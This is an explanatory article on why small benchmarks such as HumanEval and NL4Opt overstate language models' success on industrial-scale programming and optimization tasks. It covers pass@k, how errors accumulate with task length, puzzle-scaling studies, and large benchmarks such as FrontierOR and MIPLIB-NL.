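# Why small test problems overstate what language models can do on industrial-scale tasks

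## What small benchmarks measure and what people infer from them

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, such as essays, computer programs or equations. Researchers test how well language models do a given kind of work using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, each with a way of scoring the answers. Many well-known benchmarks consist of toy problems, which are short problems written for a test, with few parts and all the needed information in the statement. Organisations mostly have different work for language models, including industrial-scale tasks such as solving planning problems with thousands or millions of unknowns and changing programs that many people have built up over years.

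People often infer from a high score on toy problems that a model can do large tasks of the same kind. How far that inference holds depends on what the toy problems contain, so this section examines two early benchmarks, HumanEval for programming and NL4Opt for optimization.

### HumanEval and pass@k

OpenAI released HumanEval in 2021 along with Codex, a language model trained on public code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) describes the benchmark, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem gives a function's name and inputs and a short description of what the function should do, and the language model writes the rest. An answer counts as correct if it passes the problem's unit tests, which are small programs that run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average,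 few enough that a wrong function sometimes passes.

A typical problem is to add up the odd numbers in even positions in a list of whole numbers, counting positions from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12, because 5 and 7 are odd and are in positions 0 and 2. The solution needs only one line of Python. The largest Codex model solved this problem in about 17% of its attempts, compared with 90% for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list and 0.5% for one that unscrambles text whose letters have been rearranged within groups of three.

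Scoring by tests was a deliberate choice. Earlier evaluations had mostly compared the text of a generated program with that of a reference program, but two correct programs can look quite different. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

The usual summary of such results is pass@1, the share of problems that a language model solves with a single attempt. Its generalisation, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it, the researchers generate n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, count the number c that pass, and compute

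pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. Suppose that 2 of 5 attempts pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 3/5, or 40%. For k = 3 there are ten ways to pick three attempts and only one way to pick three wrong ones, so the result is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. The benchmark's score is the average of these values over all its problems.

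With 200 attempts per problem, the largest Codex scored 28.8% on pass@1, 46.8% on pass@10 and 72.3% on pass@100. The higher figures apply when somebody can recognise the right attempt among the wrong ones, as the unit tests do in the benchmark. A user who has no tests and wants one working function can expect a success rate much closer to pass@1.

### NL4Opt and the parts of an optimization problem

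Solving an optimization problem means choosing the best plan among many possible ones. The problem has variables, the quantities to decide; an objective, the quantity to maximize or minimize; and constraints, the conditions that any acceptable plan must meet. Together these make up a formulation, which is usually written as code. A solver is software that finds the best solution of a formulation.

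An item from the NL4Opt data shows how the parts fit together. It appears in Ramamonjison, Li and colleagues (2022), *Augmenting Operations Research with Auto-Formulation of Optimization Models from Problem Descriptions*. A farmer has 500 acres for turnips and pumpkins. An acre of turnips needs 50 minutes of watering and $80 of pesticide and brings in $300; an acre of pumpkins needs 90 minutes and $50 and brings in $450. The farmer has 40,000 minutes for watering and $34,000 for pesticide. With x acres of turnips and y acres of pumpkins, the formulation is:

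```
maximize    300x + 450y            (revenue)
subject to     x +    y  ≤    500  (land)
             50x +  90y  ≤ 40,000  (watering)
             80x +  50y  ≤ 34,000  (pesticide)
               x,     y  ≥      0
```

This is a linear program because the objective and constraints are sums of fixed multiples of the variables. Pumpkins earn more per acre, but 500 acres of them would take 45,000 minutes of watering. The best plan is 125 acres of turnips and 375 of pumpkins, which brings in $206,250. It uses all the land and watering time and leaves $5,250 of the pesticide money unspent.

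In this kind of test, the language model translates the words into a formulation, and the solver does the arithmetic. The solver cannot check the translation. If the model swaps the two watering times, the solver still returns a plan to grow 500 acres of pumpkins, for which the farmer has too little water. A formulation that runs and returns a solution but encodes the wrong problem is a silent failure.

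NL4Opt began as a 2022 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *NL4Opt Competition* (Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,101 word problems, of which 289 were used for the final test. Three-quarters of the test problems came from production, transportation and the sciences, to test whether a system could handle unfamiliar subjects. The rest came from the same fields as the training problems (sales, advertising and investment). The problems varied more in subject than in size. The average problem in the whole set has 2.08 variables and 2.83 constraints, so the farmer's problem is of about average size.

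The competition gave partial credit. Its accuracy measure scored the objective and each constraint separately, so a formulation of the farmer's problem with one wrong constraint would get three-quarters of the marks, even though the resulting plan might be useless. The best entry scored 0.899 on this measure. After the competition, the organisers tried ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) without training it on their data, and it scored 0.927. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the stricter test that later researchers have mostly used. A solver runs the generated formulation, and the answer counts only if the best value matches the answer key. Scores from 2022 and 2026 on the same 289 problems are therefore not directly comparable.

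### Why the problems are small

Even toy problems take a lot of work to write well. A team of 20 engineers and operations-research experts spent three months on the first 600 NL4Opt problems, and at least two people verified each one. OpenAI's researchers wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, a code-sharing site that already contained solutions to existing programming puzzles. Writing and checking an industrial-scale problem would have taken far more work.

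Small problems are also quick to run and easy to check. Evaluating a model on HumanEval with 200 attempts per problem means running 32,800 programs, which is practical when each program is a few lines long. Experts could read ChatGPT's formulations one by one and mark the mistakes, but nobody could check a formulation with 100,000 constraints that way.

The word-problem format also limits how large a problem can be. *MiniOpt* (2026) points out that when the numbers are in the text itself, the text gets longer as the problem grows. A paragraph can hold the data for two crops but not for several thousand, so larger problems need a format that keeps the data in separate files from the description.

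The people who built these benchmarks acknowledged their limits. Chen and colleagues compared some of the HumanEval problems to simple interview questions for programmers, and noted that Codex struggled with longer specifications and descriptions of whole systems. The organisers of the NL4Opt competition wrote that their problems were less complex than real ones and that ChatGPT's performance on realistic problems "remains unclear".

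### Ranking systems and predicting success

Scores then rose quickly. Codex had a HumanEval pass@1 of 28.8% in 2021, and *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists 69.5% for Phind-CodeLlama, an open language model with 34 billion parameters. When Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues tested six language models for *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 failed only 2 of the 164 problems. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) lists a best NL4Opt result of 97.3%, from a system called LLMOPT.

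A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. All six language models tested by Sharifloo and colleagues solved the same 113 HumanEval problems, so any difference between them had to come from the other 51. NL4Opt is a less clear case, since many systems still score around 80% on it and part of the shortfall comes from mistakes in the answer key. *OptiSkill* (September 2026) still uses NL4Opt as one of its test sets.

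People can draw two different conclusions from high scores on small benchmarks. One is the ranking reading, that the language model with the higher score is also the better choice for large tasks. The other is the level reading, that a language model that solves 95% of the toy problems should solve about 95% of the large ones. Writers often switch between the two without saying so. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) describes HumanEval as a way to compare the strengths and weaknesses of language models, which is the ranking reading, and also as a way to assess their "practical performance", which is close to the level reading.

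A benchmark can rank models correctly and still overstate how often they succeed on industrial problems. In *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, then a current OpenAI language model, on NL4Opt and on MIPLIB-NL, a benchmark they derived from real industrial formulations. Its pass@1 was 81.8% on NL4Opt and 39.1% on MIPLIB-NL, and it ranked first on both among the nine general-purpose language models and variants compared. A company that relied on NL4Opt scores would have chosen the best of the nine for MIPLIB-NL, but would have expected about twice its actual success rate there.

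A benchmark's ranking is enough to choose between two products. It is of little help in deciding whether a formulation can go to the solver without an expert's review, because that depends on how often such formulations will be wrong.

Using small benchmarks to rank models also has weaknesses. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, some language models specially trained on optimization problems scored higher than GPT-5.1 on NL4Opt but did not keep that lead. Rankings are also less informative when the leading systems all score near the maximum. On HumanEval, those systems may differ by only two or three problems, each worth 0.6 percentage points. The order can even change between two benchmarks of short functions. Of six language models, Llama-3.3-70B had the most failures on HumanEval, 32, but the fewest on BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of 148 harder functions that use external software libraries.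 It failed 101 of those, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 109. Sharifloo and colleagues attribute part of this reversal to the tests. Llama tended to follow the wording literally, which the strict tests rewarded, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes lost marks for following sensible programming conventions. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about which of the two is the better programmer, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on the way a benchmark scores answers.

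### How a large task can differ from a small one

The drop from 81.8% to 39.1% may have more than one cause, because a large task can differ from a toy problem in several ways at once. For example, the farmer might join a cooperative with 200 fields, 40 possible crops and a 52-week season.

- The formulation has many more parts. One decision for each crop in each field already makes 8,000 variables, and every part is an opportunity for a mistake.
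- Most of the parts repeat. A water limit for every field in every week comes to 10,400 constraints, all from one rule. Such a constraint family has to appear in the code as a rule over fields and weeks, with the numbers read from data files.
- The constraints interact. Fields that share a reservoir compete for its water, and what one field uses in May is gone in June, so an error in one place can change the plan in another.
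- The problem may match no textbook example. The authors of NL4Opt problems worked from templates, while a cooperative has its own contracts and rules on crop rotation. Familiar patterns can mislead even on a small scale: on the one HumanEval problem that defeated all six language models, which concerned nested brackets, every one of them solved the standard puzzle about balanced brackets instead.
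- In programming, new code has to work with code that exists elsewhere. A HumanEval function mostly stands alone, whereas a change to a company's billing system depends on hundreds of other files.
- Checking is harder. Answer keys can be wrong, tests can miss errors, and published problems can turn up in a language model's training data, which is known as contamination. These faults can push a score up or down, on small benchmarks as well as large ones.
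- The test set-up may differ from the way people work. Many benchmarks are single-shot: the language model answers from the prompt alone, without running anything or revising. The same language model may do better as an agent, working in a loop with tools such as a file system, a solver or a test suite.

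## Problem size and the accumulation of errors

A language model has more chances to make a mistake on a larger task. This is easiest to see when a problem gets longer but is otherwise the same, such as a sum with more numbers, a puzzle with more moves or a delivery route with more cities.

### Success over many steps

Suppose that a task has n steps and that one mistake spoils the result. Suppose also that the language model gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened in the other steps. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, the chance of getting the first three right is p × p × p, and for the whole task

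success = pⁿ

To find the length at which success falls to some level s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n ln(p) = ln(s), so

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% | 693 steps |

Suppose a language model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps. When p is close to 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69/(1 − p) steps without an error. A model with a tenth of the error rate can therefore do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

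This difference is hard to see on small problems. On a benchmark of 164 five-step problems, the first language model in the table would fail about eight and the second about one, and a few faulty tests could obscure even that gap. On 100-step problems, the first would fail almost two-thirds of the time and the second one time in ten.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a step. The farming cooperative in the previous section had 10,400 weekly water limits. If a language model wrote them out one by one, with 99.9% accuracy on each, it would get them all right about three times in 100,000. If it wrote them as a single rule covering all fields and weeks, that would be one step. The number of variables or constraints in a formulation can therefore be a poor guide to n, the number of steps.

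### One easy step, many times

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and then tests its assumptions on a task in which every step is easy. The researchers gave the language model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the words in order, so the task needed no planning.

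In the first experiment, seven open language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without writing out any working. Five of the seven got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, 86% of the runs would still have been free of mistakes by then, so the accuracy of individual steps had fallen as the task went on.

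Accuracy could have fallen over successive turns because the text in front of the language model was getting longer, or because it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by rewriting the record of the earlier turns. When they made all the earlier answers correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they put in, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. They call this effect self-conditioning. Smaller models lost accuracy from both causes.

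Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models used thinking, a mode in which they write out extended reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers.

Written reasoning also let language models compute much longer sums in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words each model could handle at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested could handle more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. They regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks, where there are more actions to choose from and some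 steps are much harder than others.

### Why the formula can be too optimistic

To find which parts of a long task go wrong, Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step the model numbered a record, copied its code, added two numbers and flagged the record if the code had appeared before. Over 20 runs, it never made a mistake in the numbering, and its error rate on the codes and sums stayed at around 0.4% to 0.5% per step. But its error rate for spotting repeated codes rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Some of the late errors were missed repeats of codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and others were false alarms about new codes. Because error rates differed between operations and one of them rose during the task, a single per-step error rate would describe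 this task badly.

Serval then made one of the language model's own record numbers 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When every later message began with the correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps, again in all 20 runs.

A longer task can lower a model's accuracy even on the first steps. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) ran four experiments with two open reasoning models, giving them the same problem in a shorter version and in one with twice as many steps. In all four experiments, accuracy on the steps that both versions shared was lower in the longer version. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists of data in the prompt. An error rate measured on short problems may therefore be too low for long ones, even at the start.

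### Why the formula can be too pessimistic

The formula assumes that mistakes are never corrected. If a language model instead does each step three times and keeps the majority answer, a step fails only when at least two attempts are wrong. If the attempts are independent and each is 99% accurate, accuracy per step rises to 99.97%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 97%. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, used repeated attempts in this way to make the arithmetic reliable when a language model worked through MD5, a standard procedure for turning a file into a short fingerprint. This took 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones. Voting only at the end seems to help less. Sinha and colleagues found that it only slightly increased the length of the sums a model could complete.

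Language models also notice and fix some of their own mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on benchmarks with step-by-step computation, models with thinking recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as models without it. But on a set of visual puzzles, the recovery rate with thinking was only 23%, and on the logic benchmark LogiQA2, models without thinking recovered more often. Agents that can run their work and see the errors are more likely to fix them.

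Differences in difficulty between tasks have a similar effect on the average. If a language model has 99.9% accuracy per step on half the tasks in a collection and 95% on the other half, its average success rate at 10 steps is 79%. Applying the formula to that average gives 10% at 100 steps. The true figure is 46%, because the model still solves nine in ten of the easier tasks, though almost none of the harder ones.

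Data on software agents show this flatter pattern. Ord (2025) calculated in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that if the error rate is constant, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the actual fraction was only a quarter to a sixth. Ord has since concluded that agents make fewer errors as a task goes on. Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant error rate, can produce the same curve, so the data do not settle the question.

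*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that no general theory yet predicts how performance falls with task length. The formula shows how quickly small error rates add up, but estimating performance on a particular task requires measurements at more than one length.

### Puzzles that grow

The best-known measurements of this kind are in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple. It used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

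The language models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Close to that size, the language models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. On the two puzzles where the researchers put a correct solution method in the prompt, accuracy collapsed at about the same size as without it.

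Part of the collapse follows from the formula alone, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. At 99% accuracy per move, success would be 73% with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and under 1% with nine. On a graph of success against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden drop.

But the results were worse than a constant error rate can explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. If its accuracy there was 97%, the formula predicts 78% with eight disks, but nearly all the solutions Claude considered at that size or above were wrong. It also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The same kind of move became harder for it in a longer puzzle, as in Zhao's experiments.

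Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the tests had caused much of the collapse. In one puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the researchers included such cases and counted them as failures. Lawsen also noted that a full list of moves for the largest Hanoi puzzles would exceed the language models' output limits, and that the models sometimes cut a list short on purpose. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several language models succeeded nearly every time, though the number of trials was small.

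In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their main finding. On Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before any output limit. On River Crossing, accuracy mostly collapsed at three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

A replication supports parts of both sides. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that output limits could not matter. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. But on River Crossing, it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four people, which takes up to 200 moves. It had much more trouble with smaller puzzles of four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings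 work.

The impossible cases therefore explain some of the reported failures, and output limits could explain only those on the very largest puzzles. The other failures are real errors in carrying out long procedures by hand, and using a short program avoids many of them.

These experiments used language models from 2025. Newer models can do far longer tasks, but their scores still fall as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), language models write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones. The drop was much smaller when the model worked as an agent in OpenAI's Codex tool.

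### Optimization problems of adjustable size

A solver plays the same part in optimization as the short program does in the Tower of Hanoi. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-Engine*, measured how much it helps as problems grow. Their benchmark generates problems in ten classes:

- five kinds of linear program: inventory, portfolio allocation, production, transportation and pollution control;
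- five kinds in which some decisions are whole numbers or yes-or-no choices: the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities), the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit), bin packing, job-shop scheduling and network flow.

Each class of problem has a size setting, such as the number of cities or items. A program draws the numbers at random, and a solver computes the best value, which becomes the answer key. The program puts the numbers into a standard description, and a language model rewrites it as a story about a business. Automatic checks then confirm that the mathematics is unchanged. The researchers generated ten problems at each size and counted an answer as correct if its value was within 0.1% of the best value.

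They tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in two main ways. In the first, the language model had to reason its way to the answer in text. In the second, it wrote code for the solver Gurobi, which then found the answer. For both language models, accuracy with text reasoning fell steeply as the problems grew, while accuracy with solver code stayed high or fell only a little. On three of the classes the researchers also tried a middle course with DeepSeek-V3.2, which could write Python for its calculations but could not call a solver. Its accuracy on these classes was as follows:

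| Problem | Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | Text only | 58.3% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| | Python, no solver | 85.0% | 70.0% | 44.0% |
| | Solver code | 91.7% | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| Knapsack | Text only | 89.2% | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| | Python, no solver | 87.7% | 83.3% | 78.6% |
| | Solver code | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| Network flow | Text only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
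| | Python, no solver | 90.0% | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| | Solver code | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The text-only failures differed by problem type. On the hard travelling salesman problems, 64% of the routes were valid, but only 2% were the shortest. On the hard network flow problems, none of the answers satisfied all the constraints. On a travelling salesman problem with four cities, DeepSeek-V3.2 listed the three possible round trips and picked the best. With eight cities there are 2,520 round trips, and it instead went to the nearest unvisited city each time and then looked for improvements. This is a sensible way to find a fairly good route by hand, but the benchmark gives credit only for the shortest.

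Solver code keeps working as problems grow because most of it does not get longer. The rule that a route enters and leaves each city once is the same for 8 cities as for 80, and the language model only has more distances to copy. Solver code is an advantage only if the model can write code that works. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a much smaller language model, did better with text on the smallest problems because only 23% of its programs for the travelling salesman and knapsack problems ran. After further training on solver code, it did better with the solver at every size.

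The researchers then changed other features of the travelling salesman, knapsack and inventory problems while keeping their size the same.

- **Wording:** They described the same problem in plain, moderately technical and highly technical language. Accuracy hardly changed.
- **Objective:** They added a fixed amount to the total, such as a compulsory detour of 10 kilometres. This made almost no difference either.
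- **Constraints:** They added one or two simple conditions. In the knapsack problem, for example, the hiker had to take exactly one of the first two items, and taking the third reduced the weight limit by 2 kg. Accuracy dropped on all three problems, with text reasoning and with solver code.

The failed answers often left out a condition or stated it wrongly. A couple of extra constraints barely change the length of a formulation, so the formula for accumulated errors cannot account for the drop. Chen, Cheng and colleagues suggest that the language models rely on the textbook versions of these problems.

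Results on existing benchmarks show the same pattern. The network problems in OptMATH typically have only about five nodes. GPT-5.1 solved 35.5% of the full benchmark with solver code and 24.1% with text reasoning.

Size alone therefore explains a great deal when a language model has to carry out every step itself, but much less when the model writes a program and a solver finds the solution. Most optimization benchmarks now test models that use a solver this way, so the number of variables is unlikely to be the main reason GPT-5.1 did so much worse on MIPLIB-NL than on NL4Opt. More likely reasons are the number of different rules and how unusual they are.

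### Correct formulations that are too slow

OPT-Engine allowed the solver 100 seconds per problem, and no problem needed that long. At industrial scale, a correct formulation can still be of little use because the solver cannot finish in time.

*FrontierOR* (2026) describes a benchmark built around this difficulty, with 180 tasks from published research papers. Each task has one tiny set of data and five large ones. The median task has about 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints on its large data. The researchers wrote a direct formulation of each task, had experts check it, and gave the solver Gurobi one processor core and one hour for each set of data. In 471 of the 900 large cases (52%), Gurobi ran out of time before it could prove that it had found the best plan. Where a figure was available, the median gap between its plan and the best value still possible was 24%. Wang, Hajek and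 colleagues (2026), who are organising a competition based on the benchmark for early 2027, put the share of unfinished cases slightly lower, at 46%, in *The FrontierOR Challenge*.

The language models had to write a complete program for each task from a description in words, without seeing the researchers' formulation. They could correct programs that crashed but got no other feedback. The best of the twelve was Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026:

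- 99% of its programs ran on the tiny data;
- on the large data, it produced a plan that broke no constraints in 69% of cases;
- in 60% of cases the plan was also within 1% of Gurobi's, or better;
- in 39% of cases it was also at least as fast as Gurobi.

Checking only whether the programs ran would make them look much better than they were. The drop from 99% to 69% is not all due to size, because some programs ran on the tiny data but gave a wrong or very poor answer there, and the researchers counted these as failures on the large data too.

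To test whether the language models failed because they misunderstood the problem, the researchers gave five of them the correct formulation for 50 tasks. This did not help on average, as the share of cases with a good and fast plan went from 29% to 28%. Claude Fable 5 improved from 34% to 44%, but three of the others got worse. Even with the right formulation, a language model has to find a method that exploits the structure of the problem, for instance by splitting it into parts that the solver can handle separately. Experts can often find such a method, and when the researchers reproduced the specialised methods from the original papers, these were good and fast in 63% of cases.

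On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Fable 5 found valid plans less often than on the whole set, but it met the full standard more often, in 51% of cases. Gurobi took so long on these tasks that its speed was easier to match. Agents that could test and revise their programs met the standard in 78% of cases.

### Jobs that have to succeed every time

Many industrial tasks are also repeated. If a language model writes a new delivery plan every week and each plan is right with probability p, the chance that k plans in a row are right is pᵏ. At 95% per plan, the chance of a year without a bad plan is 7%. At 99% per plan, it is 59%. To reach 95% for the year, each plan would have to be right 99.9% of the time.

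This is the opposite of pass@k, where only one of k attempts has to be right. A language model that is right 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a pass@5 of 99.999% but gets all five attempts right only 59% of the time.

Repeated runs of the same task also may not be independent. Zhao cites an analysis of repeated test runs by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In 83% of the sets of runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A success rate of 90% might mean that every task fails one time in ten, or that nine tasks out of ten always succeed and the tenth never does. In the second case, five successes in a row are as likely as one. The company's prospects depend on which kind of task it has, and it can find this out by running its own task several times, but not from an average benchmark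 score.

The company can also avoid much of the repetition. If the rules stay the same from week to week, the language model can write the formulation once, an expert can review it, and the same code can run every week with new data.

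## Repeated structure in large optimization models

Optimization code that a company can rerun every week with new data consists of a few rules applied to tables of numbers. A language model can therefore define tens of thousands of constraints in a page of code, but one error on that page can make thousands of them wrong.

### Two rules and 26,520 constraints

Suppose that a company makes 50 products at 10 plants and plans 52 weeks ahead. It has to decide how much of each product to make at each plant in each week, which gives 50 × 10 × 52 = 26,000 production variables. Another 26,000 variables stand for the stock of each product at each plant at the end of each week. Two rules connect them:

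```
for each product p, plant f and week t:
    stock[p,f,t] = stock[p,f,t−1] + made[p,f,t] − demand[p,f,t]

for each plant f and week t:
    (sum over all products p of hours[p] × made[p,f,t]) ≤ capacity[f,t]
```

The letters in brackets are indexes. The stock-balance rule applies to every combination of product, plant and week, so it produces 26,000 constraints. The capacity rule adds up the working hours for all the products at a plant, so it produces only one constraint for each plant and week, for a total of 520.

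For each rule, the language model has to decide which indexes to repeat over, which to sum over, and how to handle the ends of each range. A mistake in any of these decisions affects the whole family of constraints that the rule generates.

Suppose the capacity rule gives every plant 1,000 working hours a week. If the language model sums over plants as well as products, there are still 520 constraints, but each one limits the whole company to 1,000 hours instead of 10,000. The solver will then either find no plan that meets demand or, if the formulation allows unmet demand, return one that leaves nine-tenths of the capacity idle. If the language model instead omits the sum over products and writes a separate limit for each product, all 50 products can use the full 1,000 hours, and the solver may schedule 50,000 hours of work at a plant that has 1,000.

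The first week also needs care because no week comes before it, so the stock-balance rule has to start from the opening stock. Suppose the language model uses the opening stock in every week. For a product with 100 units in stock at a plant and a demand of 120 a week, the company should make 20 units in week 1 and 120 in each of the other 51 weeks, a total of 6,140. In the faulty formulation, the same 100 units are available again every week, so the solver plans only 20 units a week, or 1,040 in total. The solver reports this as the best plan, and its low cost may be mistaken for a real saving.

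A test with one plant and one week would reveal neither the extra sum over plants nor the repeated opening stock, because summing over one plant changes nothing and the only week is the first. Counting the constraints would not reveal these errors either, because both faulty formulations have exactly 26,520. A useful test can still be small enough to check by hand, but it needs at least two plants, three weeks (a first, a middle and a last), and limits tight enough to affect the plan.

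Ranges in real formulations are often less regular than this. For example, a watch rota for eight cadets on a training ship has 28 periods that repeat in a cycle. Each period needs two or three cadets, and no cadet may serve two periods in a row or more than two in any six consecutive periods. The six periods that start with period 26 are therefore 26, 27, 28, 1, 2 and 3. A language model that treats period 28 as the end leaves out five of the 28 six-period windows for every cadet. In other models, rules apply to every pair of jobs, to overlapping groups of activities, or to separate copies of a network for each type of goods.

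### From solver files to word problems

The watch rota comes from MIPLIB, a public library of mixed-integer programs, optimization problems in which some or all variables must be whole numbers. Robert Bixby and two colleagues created it in 1992 to give researchers access to real problems, and it has since become a standard test set for comparing solvers. The sixth edition is MIPLIB 2017. In *MIPLIB 2017*, Gleixner, Hendel and colleagues describe how they chose its 1,065 problems from 5,721 candidates and picked 240 of them for benchmarking solvers.

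MIPLIB files are written for solvers. They list every constraint separately, without a description in words, so the stock-balance rule above would appear as 26,000 unrelated-looking constraints. To build MIPLIB-NL, the benchmark on which GPT-5.1 scored 39.1%, Li and colleagues had to recover the rules from such files. They did this for 223 problems, in three stages:

1. Experts in operations research looked for patterns in the variable names, the numbers and the blocks of similar constraints. They also read papers about the original problem where they could find them. From these clues they worked out the groups of variables and the constraint families.
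2. They wrote a clause in plain language for each group and each family, such as "for each facility and time period". A language model could then polish the wording, but it was not allowed to add or change any content.
3. Several language models received only the description and the data, and each had up to eight attempts at the problem. If at least one attempt gave the right result, the description counted as complete. If none did, experts went through the description for errors, often with a language model as an assistant.

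The checking stage caught the experts' own index errors. Their first description of a job-scheduling problem called 30n20b8 led to a plan with a lower objective value than the known optimum, so a rule was missing. They tested the plan against the original file, found which constraints it broke, and saw that jobs could run only at certain times in a repeating cycle. After they added this rule, the best plan's objective value was higher than the known optimum, so the description was now too strict. They put the known best plan into the new formulation, found the constraint that blocked it, and removed a rule that did not belong there. The two objective values then matched.

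The 223 problems in MIPLIB-NL are probably easier than a random sample of MIPLIB would be, because the set favours problems whose rules an expert can recognise and describe clearly. More than half of the problems the experts could not reconstruct had meaningless variable names, such as x1 and x2. Others were too large or tangled, or made no sense when described in words, such as a network in which a road is 87% connected. Li and colleagues estimate that even with plenty of time and staff, they could have reconstructed only 400 to 500 problems.

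Some of the problems aren't industrial, including a jigsaw puzzle, problems from random graphs, and problems made up to test solvers. Some are also small. Of the 223 problems, 67 have fewer than 1,000 variables and constraints in total. One of the smallest, pk1, has 86 variables and 45 constraints, according to MIPLIB's *tag benchmark* page. Across all the problems, the median is 2,183 variables and 1,388 constraints, and the maximums are 283,648 and 1,050,112.

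### Keeping the data out of the description

MIPLIB-NL keeps each problem's numbers in separate files, whereas most earlier benchmarks include them in the text. The prompt contains the rules in words, a few general quantities, and a description of each file's location and contents. The language model writes a program that reads the numbers when it runs.

Using a description of the problem and its data instead of the full MIPLIB file keeps the prompts short. The jigsaw puzzle, for example, has 81 square pieces that must fit on a 9 × 9 grid so that touching edges match. The description and a table with the four edges of each piece take up 3.3 kilobytes. The MIPLIB file for the same puzzle takes up 15.9 megabytes, because it lists every way in which a piece in one position restricts the pieces next to it. Differences this large are rare, but the median MIPLIB file is still 6.5 times as large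 as the description and data together.

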